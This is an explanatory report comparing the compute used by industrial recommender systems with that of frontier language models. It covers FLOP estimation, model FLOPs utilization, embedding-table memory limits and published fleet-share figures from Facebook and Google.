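# Training and inference compute of industrial recommenders compared with frontier language models

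## What are the two kinds of system, and how is their compute measured?

A recommender predicts how a person will respond to items and uses the predictions to choose what to show. Recommenders order the posts in a social feed, pick the next video, and decide which product or advertisement fills a slot on a page. *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that recommendations led to up to 75% of the films people watched on Netflix and 60% of the videos they watched on YouTube. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, predicts text and produces it piece by piece. Companies train and run both kinds of system on large numbers of specialised chips. The amount of arithmetic this takes, usually called compute, is a common measure of an AI system's size.

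### One request to a recommender

When someone opens a social media app, the company's servers may have thousands of relevant posts to choose from. Gupta and colleagues describe how Facebook narrows them down. A light filter, sometimes as simple as logistic regression (an old statistical method), first reduces the number of posts by orders of magnitude. Larger neural networks then score the remaining posts, and the person sees the top few tens. Engineers usually call the filtering step retrieval and the scoring step ranking. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, treats this division as standard for large web, video and social platforms, and adds an optional last stage in which business rules can reorder the list.

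The ranking model scores items, which are called candidates. Its inputs describe one person and one candidate. Some inputs are numbers, such as the person's age. Others are categories, such as the type of device or the items the person has liked. The model looks these up in embedding tables, which are large tables that store a list of learned numbers for each user, item or category. The output is a probability, such as the probability that this person will click on this post. The servers repeat the calculation for every candidate, sort the results and show the best.

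All of this happens while the person waits. Gupta and colleagues put the time limit at tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and the system cuts off ranking jobs that overrun, which somewhat lowers the quality of the recommendations. The newest MLCommons benchmark has 2,000 candidates per request and requires 99% of requests to finish within 80 milliseconds. According to MLCommons, ranking typically takes most of a recommender's machine-learning compute, so comparing recommenders with language models mostly means comparing ranking models with language models.

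### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, it predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training program uses the errors to adjust the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Afterwards, a user supplies a prompt, and the model computes the answer one token at a time, appending each token to the text before computing the next. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) explains that a prompt can contain instructions or a few worked examples for a new task, which the model then attempts without any change to its parameters. One compute-intensive round of training can therefore serve many uses.

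The reference case is GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens.

### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A GFLOP is a billion FLOP, a TFLOP is a trillion, and a petaflop is 10^15. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day (86,400 seconds) at one petaflop per second, which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

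Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, warns that some measuring tools count the pair as one operation, while chip makers advertise it as two. Epoch AI counts two. Mixing the two conventions can make a compute estimate wrong by a factor of two.

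Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Inference compute is the FLOP used to run the trained model, whether per request, per token or over its lifetime.

### Estimating training compute by counting operations

Someone who knows the design of a model and the amount of data can multiply:

training compute ≈ 3 × FLOP per forward pass × number of samples

The forward pass calculates a prediction from an input. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the network's layers from the error in the prediction. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, which is used to adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much compute as the forward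 pass alone. This factor of three is a heuristic, and the first layer takes less because there is no earlier layer that requires the second calculation.

In a language model like GPT-3, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token in the forward pass and 6 in training. For GPT-3:

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

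*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* uses the unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion and reports 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The calculation leaves out attention, the operation that lets a token's representation draw on other tokens, because attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the total in such models.

GPT-3's training compute is a convenient yardstick but an old one, so a recommender that matches it has reached the frontier of 2020. Wei and colleagues list Google's PaLM, from 2022, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times as much. By July 2025 a significant number of developers had passed 10^25 FLOP, about 32 times GPT-3's compute, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

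The factor of 6 applies only to parameters that take part in the arithmetic for a given token, so a large parameter count can be a very misleading guide to compute. Google's Switch Transformer, for example, sends each token through a small part of the network. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that it has 1,500 billion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but that its training took 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's total. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise multiplies 6 by the parameters active per token and leaves out the input embedding. Epoch AI also assigns zero FLOP to an embedding lookup, which only fetches stored numbers. Recommenders' parameters are mostly in embedding tables, so this convention excludes nearly all of them from the calculation.

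The remaining compute is the neural network's arithmetic per sample, where a sample is typically one person paired with one item. An older MLCommons benchmark model needs about 40 million FLOP to score one candidate. Training such a model would take roughly 120 million FLOP per sample, so it would need about 2.6 quadrillion samples to match GPT-3's training compute.

### Estimating it from chips and time

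When the design is secret but the hardware is known, a different product gives the same quantity:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU × training time in seconds

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a model's own calculations achieve. For a language model, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) expresses it as tokens per second times the FLOP required per token, divided by the peak rate. Engineers often save memory by having chips discard intermediate results and recompute them later, and MFU excludes this repeated work.

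Patterson and colleagues report that GPT-3 was trained on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days, with each chip running at a measured 24.6 TFLOP/s against a peak of 125. The MFU is therefore about 20%, and the total is 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. This matches the operation count exactly, but the two figures may not be independent, because OpenAI supplied both the measured speed and the total FLOP, and Patterson and colleagues may have derived the training time from the total. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes a Google dialogue model, provides a cleaner example, with 1,024 TPU v3 chips running at 56.5% of a 123 TFLOP/s peak for 57.7 days, or 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP.

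MFU is usually the least certain input to a compute estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, puts typical utilization in large distributed runs at 30–50%, but GPT-3 falls below that range and LaMDA above it. The Beam run, on current Nvidia B300 chips, reached 21% in steady operation and averaged 18% including restarts. An outsider who assumed 40% for this run would have overestimated its compute by about a factor of two. Recommenders can fall further outside the typical range because their chips may spend much of their time fetching table entries.

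The peak rate also depends on whether the arithmetic is sparse, meaning that it skips zeros, or dense. Nvidia specifies 360 petaflop/s of sparse arithmetic for a rack of 72 GB200 chips. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) calculates the ordinary dense rate as half that, or 2,500 TFLOP/s per chip.

For these reasons Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information. Its estimates are often published with three significant digits, but its uncertainty labels show that they are much less precise. With 90% confidence, a "confident" entry is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept estimates from the hardware or from the architecture, within a 30% margin of error. This margin is narrower largely because developers have their own logs,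 while Epoch AI relies mostly on public documents.

### Cycles, chips, electricity and FLOP

Training GPT-3 and LaMDA took similar amounts of arithmetic on chips with nearly the same peak rate, but the two runs look quite different by other measures.

| Measure | GPT-3 | LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Chips | 10,000 | 1,024 |
| Chip-days | 148,000 | about 59,000 |
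| MFU | about 20% | 56.5% |
| Electricity | 1,287 MWh | 451 MWh |

LaMDA's training run used 13% more FLOP but only a tenth of the chips and little more than a third of the electricity. Most of the difference comes from utilization. Chip-days are even less reliable for comparing runs from different years, because a GB200 has 20 times the peak rate of a V100, so a chip-day in 2026 can represent 20 times as much arithmetic as one in 2020.

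A chip's electricity use tracks the arithmetic it performs only when arithmetic is the limiting factor. Enskat and Wiesner ran almost 3,000 small language-model training jobs on six types of graphics processor and varied, among other things, how many text samples the chip handled at once. With 128 samples, MFU was between 28% and 44%. With one sample, it fell below 1.3%, yet the chips still drew about 60% as much power. The standard "GPU utilization" reading was also a poor guide to arithmetic, because it records the share of time in which a chip is running anything at all. On one AMD model, it stayed at 100% throughout.

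Data-centre studies often measure compute in processor cycles, which are ticks of the chip's clock. A cycle passes whether the chip is multiplying or waiting for memory. Gupta and colleagues found that embedding-table operations alone took nearly 15% of AI inference cycles across Facebook's data centres, though these operations involve very little arithmetic. Recommenders' share of a company's AI cycles may therefore differ from their share of its FLOP.

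### One run and a whole fleet

Training compute is measured for one model, while a fleet share is the fraction of a company's total AI computing capacity used by one kind of work, including every model, every experiment and all serving. Patterson and colleagues point out that a final training run leaves out the attempts before it. They also report that most companies use more energy serving models than training them, and cite a 2019 Nvidia estimate that inference made up 80–90% of the machine-learning workload.

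Gupta and colleagues mention that a single data centre may use hundreds of recommendation models. Hundreds of modest models, retrained often and run each time anyone opens an app, could use most of a fleet's compute even if none came near the largest language-model training run of the day. A high fleet share for recommenders is therefore not evidence that any single recommender is giant, and we can learn little about how a company uses its chips from a list of the largest runs.

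### Training that does not stop

The idea of a run is also harder to apply to recommenders. GPT-3 trained on a fixed amount of text and stopped after 300 billion tokens, but a recommender's material keeps changing as new posts and products arrive every minute and people's tastes shift. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), by Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta, contrasts a language model's static vocabulary of around 100,000 entries with a recommender's, which has billions and changes continuously. Companies therefore commonly use streaming training, in which the model learns from each new example as it becomes available, with no fixed end.

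The natural measure of training compute for a recommender that trains continuously is a rate. For example, a recommender whose training cluster sustains 10 petaflop/s would use 10 petaflop/s-days every day and reach GPT-3's total of 3,640 after 364 days. Its total would be about a twelfth of GPT-3's over a month and about five times GPT-3's over five years. Epoch AI's accounting rule for language models, which adds the compute of any earlier model that a new one builds on, would not give a fixed total either, because the sum would grow for as long as the company kept training the model. Any total for this kind of recommender therefore depends on the period chosen, which for Zhai and colleagues was a year.

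## Why can a recommender with trillions of parameters need so little arithmetic?

Nearly all of a large recommender's parameters sit in embedding tables, and each prediction reads only a few rows of them. The standard design is the deep learning recommendation model (DLRM), which combines embedding tables with small neural networks. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes the open-source version that Facebook released that year.

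### From a person and a post to a probability

A DLRM begins with embedding lookups. Each categorical input has its own table, with one row per category. To look up a category, the program goes straight to its row and copies the numbers there, which takes no arithmetic. Multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 at the category's position and 0 everywhere else would give the same result. For a table with a million rows of 64 numbers, that multiplication would take 128 million FLOP, nearly all of them on zeros.

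Some inputs contain several categories, such as all the pages a person has liked. For these, the program fetches one row per page and adds the rows together, position by position, to get a single list of 64 numbers. This step, called pooling, takes one addition for each number fetched.

A small neural network (the bottom network) turns the numerical inputs into a list of the same length. The model then computes the dot product of every pair of lists by multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. This feature interaction step lets the model pick up combinations, such as a certain kind of person with a certain kind of post. A second network (the top network) uses the dot products and the bottom network's output to compute the probability of a click.

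The weights of the two networks are the model's dense parameters. Unlike the table entries, they all take part in the arithmetic for every sample.

### Counting the FLOP in a small model

Naumov and colleagues tested a DLRM of about 540 million parameters on advertising click logs. Each sample had 13 numerical and 26 categorical inputs, and each table row held 16 numbers. The layer sizes they give are enough to estimate how much arithmetic one prediction takes.

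| Part of the model | Parameters | Parameters used per prediction | FLOP per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 embedding tables | about 540 million | 416 | 0 |
| Bottom network | 155,000 | 155,000 | 310,000 |
| Feature interaction | 0 | 0 | 11,000 |
| Top network | 319,000 | 319,000 | 640,000 |

The total is just under a million FLOP. If every table grew to ten times as many rows because the company had more users and advertisements, the model would have 5.4 billion parameters, but a prediction would still read 26 rows and take just under a million FLOP. A dense language model, which uses nearly all its weights for every token, would go from about 1.1 billion FLOP per token to 11 billion if it grew by the same factor.

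The extra rows do take up memory. *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) describes training three of Meta's production models on a cluster of up to 128 Nvidia A100 chips. The largest model had 12 trillion parameters in a few tables, each with about 10 billion rows of 256 numbers, yet it needed only 5 million FLOP per sample. Stored in the ordinary way, its parameters and the extra values that the training algorithm keeps for adjusting them would have filled 96 terabytes. The engineers reduced this to 24 terabytes, which just fitted into the cluster's combined memory. A recommender can therefore need many chips to store its tables, however little arithmetic it does.

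### Recommenders and language models side by side

*MAD-Max Beyond Single-Node* (Hsia, Golden and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct published comparison. The paper, from researchers at Meta and Harvard, presents a tool for predicting how fast large models will train. It compares three of Meta's recommenders, DLRM-A, DLRM-B and DLRM-C, with GPT-3 and two generations of Meta's LLaMA language models. The recommenders had roughly 2 to 68 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Virtually all of these were in embeddings, while almost all of the language models' parameters were in the layers that do the computing.

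The table below compares some of these models with Mudigere and colleagues' largest one. The FLOP are for a forward pass, and the last column shows FLOP per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | FLOP per sample or token | FLOP per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model of Mudigere and colleagues | 12 trillion | 5 million | 0.0000004 |
| DLRM-B | 332 billion | 60 million | 0.0002 |
| DLRM-A | 793 billion | 638 million | 0.0008 |
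| Hypothetical mixture-of-experts language model | 1.8 trillion | 550 billion | 0.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 130 billion | 2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 350 billion | 2 |

DLRM-A has more than four times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needs about 550 times less arithmetic per prediction. Its embedding tables hold 99.96% of its parameters, which leaves about 317 million dense ones. Twice that is 634 million, almost exactly its FLOP per sample. So the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter works for recommenders too, if one counts only the dense parameters.

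Mixture-of-experts language models, such as the Switch Transformer, fall in between because each token passes through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Hsia and colleagues simulated a hypothetical design in which each token uses 2 of 16 experts, leaving most of the 1.8 trillion parameters unused for that token. The model still does several hundred times as much arithmetic per parameter as DLRM-A.

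Although recommenders need little arithmetic, Hsia and colleagues found that they need more than 20 times as much memory bandwidth for lookups as language models do. The difference is much greater for some pairs of models. DLRM-A looks up 22.6 megabytes of table entries per sample, about 460 times the 49 kilobytes that GPT-3 looks up per token.

Samples and tokens are not equivalent units. A training run can be large even with low FLOP per sample, because recommenders process samples very quickly. DLRM-A trained on 1.2 million samples per second.

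### Why the chips run far below their peak

Recommenders also tend to use a smaller share of the arithmetic their chips could do (model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU). *Kunlun* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's advertising models, puts MFU at 3–15% for existing recommenders that combine behaviour histories with other inputs, compared with 40–60% for language models.

Memory is the main reason. When a DLRM pools embedding rows, it does one addition for each number it reads. Each number is usually four bytes long, so this is 0.25 FLOP per byte, which matches the figure Gupta and colleagues report for embedding operations. They report 18 FLOP per byte for the fully connected layers of a neural network. The machines that Mudigere and colleagues used could do about 100 FLOP in TF32, a reduced-precision number format common in training, in the time it took to fetch one byte from the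 chips' own memory. A chip that only pooled embeddings would therefore reach about 0.25% of its peak arithmetic rate, even when reading from memory at full speed.

The rows are also scattered. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast cache, but one person's rows are rarely useful for the next. On Facebook's servers, Gupta and colleagues counted 8 cache misses per thousand instructions for embedding operations, compared with 0.2 for fully connected layers.

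Large tables must be spread over many chips, so the chips have to exchange the rows they have looked up before the rest of the calculation can continue. In Hsia and colleagues' survey of Meta's training clusters, chips spent 14–32% of all their hours communicating while doing no computation. Language models have this problem too, but more of their communication happens while the chips are computing.

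The shape of the arithmetic also matters, because chips reach their peak speed on large, regular matrix multiplications. Hou and colleagues attribute the low MFU to memory-bound steps and to the short embeddings and oddly shaped matrices that result from a recommender's hundreds of different inputs. Part of the problem comes from older designs. *RankMixer* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok's owner ByteDance, says that ranking models grew out of hand-built modules designed for CPUs, and that many of these modules are limited by memory access on modern chips.

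Finally, one person's history may contain thousands of recorded actions and another's only a dozen. The simple way to process them together is to pad the short histories with zeros, but *TurboGR* (Chai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that zeros made up half of a batch of about a million table lookups. Without padding, chips that receive short histories finish early and wait for the others. In the Huawei team's tests, the lightly loaded chips spent nearly half their time waiting.

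A chip with low MFU can still be working close to its memory bandwidth limit. Hsia and colleagues say that embedding lookups, which do very little arithmetic, typically use about 80% of the available bandwidth.

The 40–60% range is for well-tuned language-model runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives more than 40% as a target, but GPT-3 reached only about 20%. For recommenders, Hou and colleagues measured MFU on a single chip, without the overheads of a full system, so a production cluster may do worse. The 3–15% range still seems sound, because Zhu and colleagues report 4.5% for ByteDance's earlier ranking model, and the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the video company Kuaishou, implies about 4.6% for the training of OneRec's predecessor.

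### Equal numbers of chips, unequal amounts of arithmetic

Two workloads can use the same number of chips but do very different amounts of arithmetic. On their 128-chip cluster, Mudigere and colleagues trained DLRM-A (under another name) at 1.2 million samples per second and the 12-trillion-parameter model at 1.7 million. Multiplying these rates by the FLOP per sample, and by three to include the backward pass, gives about 2,300 TFLOP/s for DLRM-A (11.5% of the cluster's TF32 peak) and 26 TFLOP/s for the larger model (0.13%). DLRM-A therefore did about 90 times as much arithmetic per second.

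The same thing happens when recommenders share a fleet with language models. Imagine 100 identical chips, 70 for recommenders and 30 for language models, and take the midpoints of Hou and colleagues' ranges, 9% and 50%:

- recommenders: 70 × 9% = the full output of 6.3 chips
- language models: 30 × 50% = the full output of 15 chips

Recommenders take up 70% of this fleet but do 30% of its arithmetic. Their share of the arithmetic would be 47% at the most favourable ends of the two utilization ranges (15% for recommenders and 40% for the rest of the fleet) and 10% at the least favourable (3% and 60%). Converting a fleet share measured in chips, chip-hours or electricity into a share of FLOP therefore requires utilization figures, which companies seldom publish.

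Start-up time can widen the gap further, because MFU covers only the time when training is under way. In an example from *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026), start-up took 34% of a 151.5-minute recommender job, compared with 0.2% of a three-week language-model run. Recommender training normally involves frequent short jobs, and each one occupies its chips during start-up without doing useful arithmetic.

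### Sequence models are closing the gap

A DLRM compresses a person's history by adding up embedding rows, which takes very little arithmetic. Newer designs treat the history as a sequence and process it much as a language model processes text. A recommender built this way throughout is called a generative recommender. Each past action passes through the network's layers, and attention relates the actions to one another, which takes far more arithmetic than adding up rows. This approach also suits the hardware better, because a chip can fetch a layer's weights once and apply them to thousands of actions.

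Hsia and colleagues modelled a modest version of this change by adding four transformer layers, the kind used in language models, and a sequence of 80 positions to two recommenders. This raised DLRM-A from 638 million to 2.6 billion FLOP per sample and DLRM-B from 60 million to 2.1 billion, while barely changing their parameter counts. The later full Kunlun model, whose inputs include histories of hundreds to thousands of events, uses 155 billion FLOP per sample in the forward pass, about 240 times as much as the original DLRM-A and somewhat more than LLaMA-65B uses per token.

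MFU rises with model size. When Chai and colleagues trained sequence recommenders on Huawei's own chips, MFU rose from 0.43% for a network with 170,000 parameters to 39% for one with 202 million. Keeping the larger network the same and doubling the length of the histories raised it to 55%. These networks are small by the standards of language models, so a recommender doesn't have to be very large to use its hardware efficiently.

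Better design also raises MFU. RankMixer sorts more than 300 inputs into a limited number of equally long groups, so the chip can run a few large multiplications instead of many small ones. Zhu and colleagues report that this raised MFU from 4.5% to 45%. When every part of its main network is active, RankMixer takes 2 FLOP per parameter, the same ratio as GPT-3. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 60% MFU for a successor with leftover older modules removed, though only for the main network of an advertising model. At Meta, Hou and colleagues raised MFU from 17% to 37%, partly by merging strings of small operations into single programs that keep intermediate results on the chip.

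The design alone does not guarantee such high utilization. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured just 1.43% for a RankMixer model on a public video dataset. That version needed only 59 million FLOP per sample, too little work to keep six chips busy, and the measurement included data-loading time. Full-scale production systems now fall in between. The *OneRec Technical Report* gives 23.7% for training, and Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) gives 20–25% for the company's largest advertising model.

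Newer recommenders still have huge tables. Meta (2026) reports an MFU of 35% for an advertising ranking model with on the order of a trillion parameters. The parameter count of such a model is still a poor guide to how much arithmetic it needs, but its chips do several times as much arithmetic as those running a typical older ranking model. Jiang and colleagues note that many deployed models keep the older, memory-bound modules even after moving to a newer main network.

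## Did recommendation once take most of the AI computing in large data centres?

The idea that recommendation dominated AI computing comes mainly from papers that Facebook engineers wrote between 2018 and 2020. Gupta and colleagues reported the best-known figure, that recommendation models used up to 79% of the AI inference cycles in Facebook's data centres. Other Facebook papers put recommendation at more than half of training. Recommendation's share is much smaller in the breakdowns Google published for the same period.

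### Inference at Facebook

*Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, 2018) described how the company ran machine learning across its data centres. All the major services relied mainly on ordinary server processors (CPUs) for inference. Ranking services such as News Feed dominated the computing load, and computer vision took only a small fraction of the resources.

Gupta and colleagues measured recommendation's share of the processor cycles that Facebook spent on AI inference in production. The total excluded training and non-AI work, such as serving web pages and storing photos. Facebook ran this inference on CPUs, including dual-socket servers with three generations of Intel processors (Haswell, Broadwell and Skylake). The chart of the results is undated, but Gupta and colleagues presented it at a conference in early 2020, so the measurements date from then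 or earlier.

The slides for Gupta and colleagues' talk give the full breakdown. RM1, RM2 and RM3 are three classes of recommendation model that the researchers studied in detail.

| Kind of model | Main use | Share of AI inference cycles |
|---|---|---|
| RM1: small network, few embedding tables | filtering | 29% |
| RM2: medium network, many tables | ranking | 30% |
| RM3: large network, few but large tables | ranking | 6% |
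| Other recommendation models | various | 15% |
| Vision and language models | understanding photos, video and text | 20% |

The first three rows add up to 65%, which matches the paper's figure for those three classes together. Adding the other recommendation models gives 80%. The paper has "up to 79%" in its introduction and "over 79%" in its chart caption, while the slides have "over 80%". On the last slide, the final two rows change to 16% and 19%, which would make the total 81%. Rounding or small revisions could explain these differences.

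Some of the same researchers gave a figure with a larger discrepancy in an earlier post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for hardware researchers. They wrote that the same four groups of recommendation models used "over 72%" of inference cycles. A gap of seven points or more is too big to come from rounding, so the share probably depended on the period or on how they counted. "Between 70% and 80%" is a safer summary than 79%.

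The result also depends on what counts as recommendation. Park, Naumov and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers*, sorted the company's inference into three categories: ranking and recommendation, vision, and language. The first covered advertisements and search as well as the feed. A definition limited to suggesting posts or products would give a lower share.

The other two categories include work that partly serves recommendation. Park and colleagues explain that vision and language models extract information from posts, which Facebook then uses for recommendations, security and detecting objectionable content. A model that recognises a dog in a photo counts as vision, even if the result is only used to help decide who sees the photo. Facebook's computing for recommendation could therefore have exceeded 80% of the total, but the published figures don't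 allow an estimate of by how much.

### Training at Facebook

The training figure usually comes from one of two papers. *Deep Learning Training in Facebook Data Centers* (Naumov, Kim and colleagues, March 2020) reports that deep learning recommendation models accounted for more than 50% of "the training demand in our data centers". *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale* (Acun, Murphy and colleagues, November 2020) reports that recommendation used more than 50% of Facebook's "total AI training cycles". The papers share an author and give the same threshold, so both figures probably come from a single internal estimate.

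Facebook's measure is less clear. Naumov and colleagues place their figure beside a chart of the server capacity required for training, which suggests that "demand" means machine time. Acun and colleagues refer to cycles. Neither paper gives an exact percentage.

Naumov and colleagues report that the computing resources used by training workloads in general grew more than fourfold in 18 months, and that the number of distributed training jobs grew up to sevenfold. Acun and colleagues give the same two multiples for an 18-month period, but for recommendation models alone. Both could be right if recommendation training grew at the same rate as other training, or figures for all training may have been misreported as figures for recommendation.

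The bigger problem is that the training fleet contained two very different kinds of machine. Acun and colleagues explain that Facebook trained its vision and language models on servers with eight graphics processors (GPUs), but most of its recommendation models on CPU servers, because the embedding tables needed so much memory. Naumov and colleagues put eight CPUs at about 20 TFLOP/s and eight accelerators at about 100 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, and at about 50 and 1,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats. If Facebook added up processor time without adjusting for these differences in speed, recommendation's share of the arithmetic capacity in use was well below its share of the cycles.

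Some of those CPU cycles also came from servers that Facebook already needed for its busy hours. Hazelwood and colleagues report that use of Facebook rises and falls over the day, which left many CPUs free for training in the quiet hours. Training a recommendation model on them at night added to recommendation's share of training cycles without requiring Facebook to buy more servers.

Facebook was already moving this work to GPUs when the two papers came out. In tests by Acun and colleagues, two production recommendation models trained 4.3 and 2.8 times as fast per watt on an eight-GPU server as on the usual CPU servers. A third model, with larger tables and more lookups, gained much less. The same training could therefore use a very different share of the fleet's electricity depending on the type of server. "More than half" is a reasonable description of machine time around 2020, but it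 is a poor guide to spending or electricity use.

### Google's workload tables

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has occasionally published breakdowns of what it uses them for. The first is in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). The most recent is in *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), which presents it alongside three earlier snapshots. One of those, for February 2020, comes from a 2021 Google paper about an inference-only chip.

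| Type of network | July 2016, inference | April 2019, training and inference | February 2020, inference | October 2022, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron or DLRM | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent network | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional network | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformer | – | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The percentages are shares of the TPUs in use. A multilayer perceptron is a stack of fully connected layers, like the two small networks inside a DLRM. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, and Google used one for translation. Convolutional networks mostly handle images. In October 2022, the transformers' 57% consisted of 31 points for large language models and 26 for BERT, an older type of language model.

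The first two columns are not comparable, so they do not establish that recommendation fell from 61% to about a quarter in less than three years. The 2016 figures cover a chip that only did inference, while the 2019 figures cover a later chip that Google also used for training. It is also not clear that the 61% was recommendation. In 2017, Jouppi and colleagues called this row "MLP", for multilayer perceptron. It consisted of two applications, and they did not give separate shares for them. One was presumably RankBrain, part of Google's search ranking, which they list among the six applications in the table. The label "MLP/DLRM" first appears in the 2023 version of the table, with the same 61%, so anyone who reads only that version could easily mistake the 2016 figure for a measurement of recommenders.

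The later figures are more informative. Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that DLRMs were "a quarter of our ML workload", and that Google used them in advertising, search ranking, YouTube and its app store. So these models served most of the products where one would expect recommenders, but their share was still far below the share at Facebook. The February 2020 column is the closest comparison, because it covers inference at about the time of Gupta and colleagues' talk. In that column, DLRMs and similar networks took 25% of the chips, less than recurrent networks or transformers.

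The table may undercount recommenders because it sorts networks by design, so a recommender that treats a person's history as a sequence could appear under recurrent networks or transformers. For recommendation to reach half of the February 2020 total, a third of the chips in the other three rows would have had to be running recommenders, and nothing in Google's papers suggests that they were. But the table also leaves out inference on CPUs, where Facebook ran nearly all of its recommenders. If Google also served many of its recommendations from CPUs, recommendation's share of Google's inference could have been much higher than 25%.

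The training share is less uncertain, because over 90% of Google's training ran on TPUs. The October 2022 figures cover one generation of chip over 30 days. If they were typical of all TPUs, recommenders made up at most 0.9 × 24% + 10%, or about 32%, of Google's training, even counting all training outside TPUs as recommendation. A different mix on Google's older chips could raise this limit, but the mix would have to be very unusual to bring recommendation to half.

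Part of the difference between the companies probably comes from their products. Facebook's main services were feeds and advertisements. Google had those too, but it also ran translation and speech recognition on a huge scale. Jouppi and colleagues recall that the first TPU project began in earnest in 2013, after a projection that three minutes of voice search per person per day would force Google to double its data centres.

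Comparable figures for other companies are lacking. Acun and colleagues name Microsoft, Netflix and Alibaba as users of deep recommendation models but give a share only for Facebook. Alibaba does not seem to have published its own share for these years.

### How small models fill a fleet

Facebook's recommenders were small apart from their embedding tables. Park and colleagues put the fully connected layers of a typical recommendation model at 1 to 10 million parameters. The company's language models had between 100 million and a billion, and its largest vision model had 829 million. At 2 FLOP per dense parameter, such a recommender needed at most about 20 million FLOP to score a candidate. A mid-sized vision model needed 8 billion multiply-add operations, or 16 billion FLOP, to classify one image, which is enough arithmetic to score at least about 800 candidates.

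The recommenders made up for this by running more often. A company can run a photo through a vision model once, store the result, and reuse it for everyone who might see the photo. But a recommendation depends on the viewer as well as the post, so the company has to compute it again for each viewer, and usually each time that viewer comes back.

Hazelwood and colleagues mention that a Facebook product could need tens of trillions of inferences per day. By 2020, Facebook's total was more than 200 trillion per day, according to Gupta and colleagues' slides. Facebook had over two billion users at the end of 2017, so this is somewhat less than 100,000 inferences per user per day. A few visits a day would be enough to reach that number, because the slides show a filtering stage that starts with 10,000 to 100,000 items. For comparison, Facebook showed people 4.5 billion translated posts per day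 around 2018.

Gupta and colleagues also timed their three classes of model on an Intel Broadwell server, which makes it possible to see where the cycles went. Scoring a single item took 0.04 milliseconds with RM1, 0.30 with RM2 and 0.60 with RM3. Yet RM1, the fastest, used 29% of all inference cycles and RM3, the slowest, used 6%. If cycles are roughly proportional to these times, then:

- RM1 ran 29 ÷ 0.04 = 725 times for every
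- 30 ÷ 0.30 = 100 runs of RM2 and
- 6 ÷ 0.60 = 10 runs of RM3.

The lightest model therefore ran about 70 times as often as the heaviest. This fits the slides, in which filtering cuts the list of items by a factor of about 100 before ranking begins. It also means that filtering took nearly as many of Facebook's inference cycles as the two classes of ranking model combined.

With this mix, the average inference takes about 0.08 milliseconds on one processor core. Two hundred trillion of them would keep about 180,000 cores busy around the clock, or 6,400 servers with 28 cores each. The real number could easily be several times higher or lower. Scoring candidates in batches saves time, but running several models on the same server slows them down. When eight copies of RM2 ran at once, each took 2.6 times as long. Facebook also needed enough servers for its busiest hour, and some of the 200 trillion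 inferences were for vision and language.

Training adds up in a similar way. Suppose a model takes one day to train on 50 servers. Training it once a year takes little compute, but retraining it every day keeps all 50 servers constantly in use, and 200 such models would occupy 10,000 servers.

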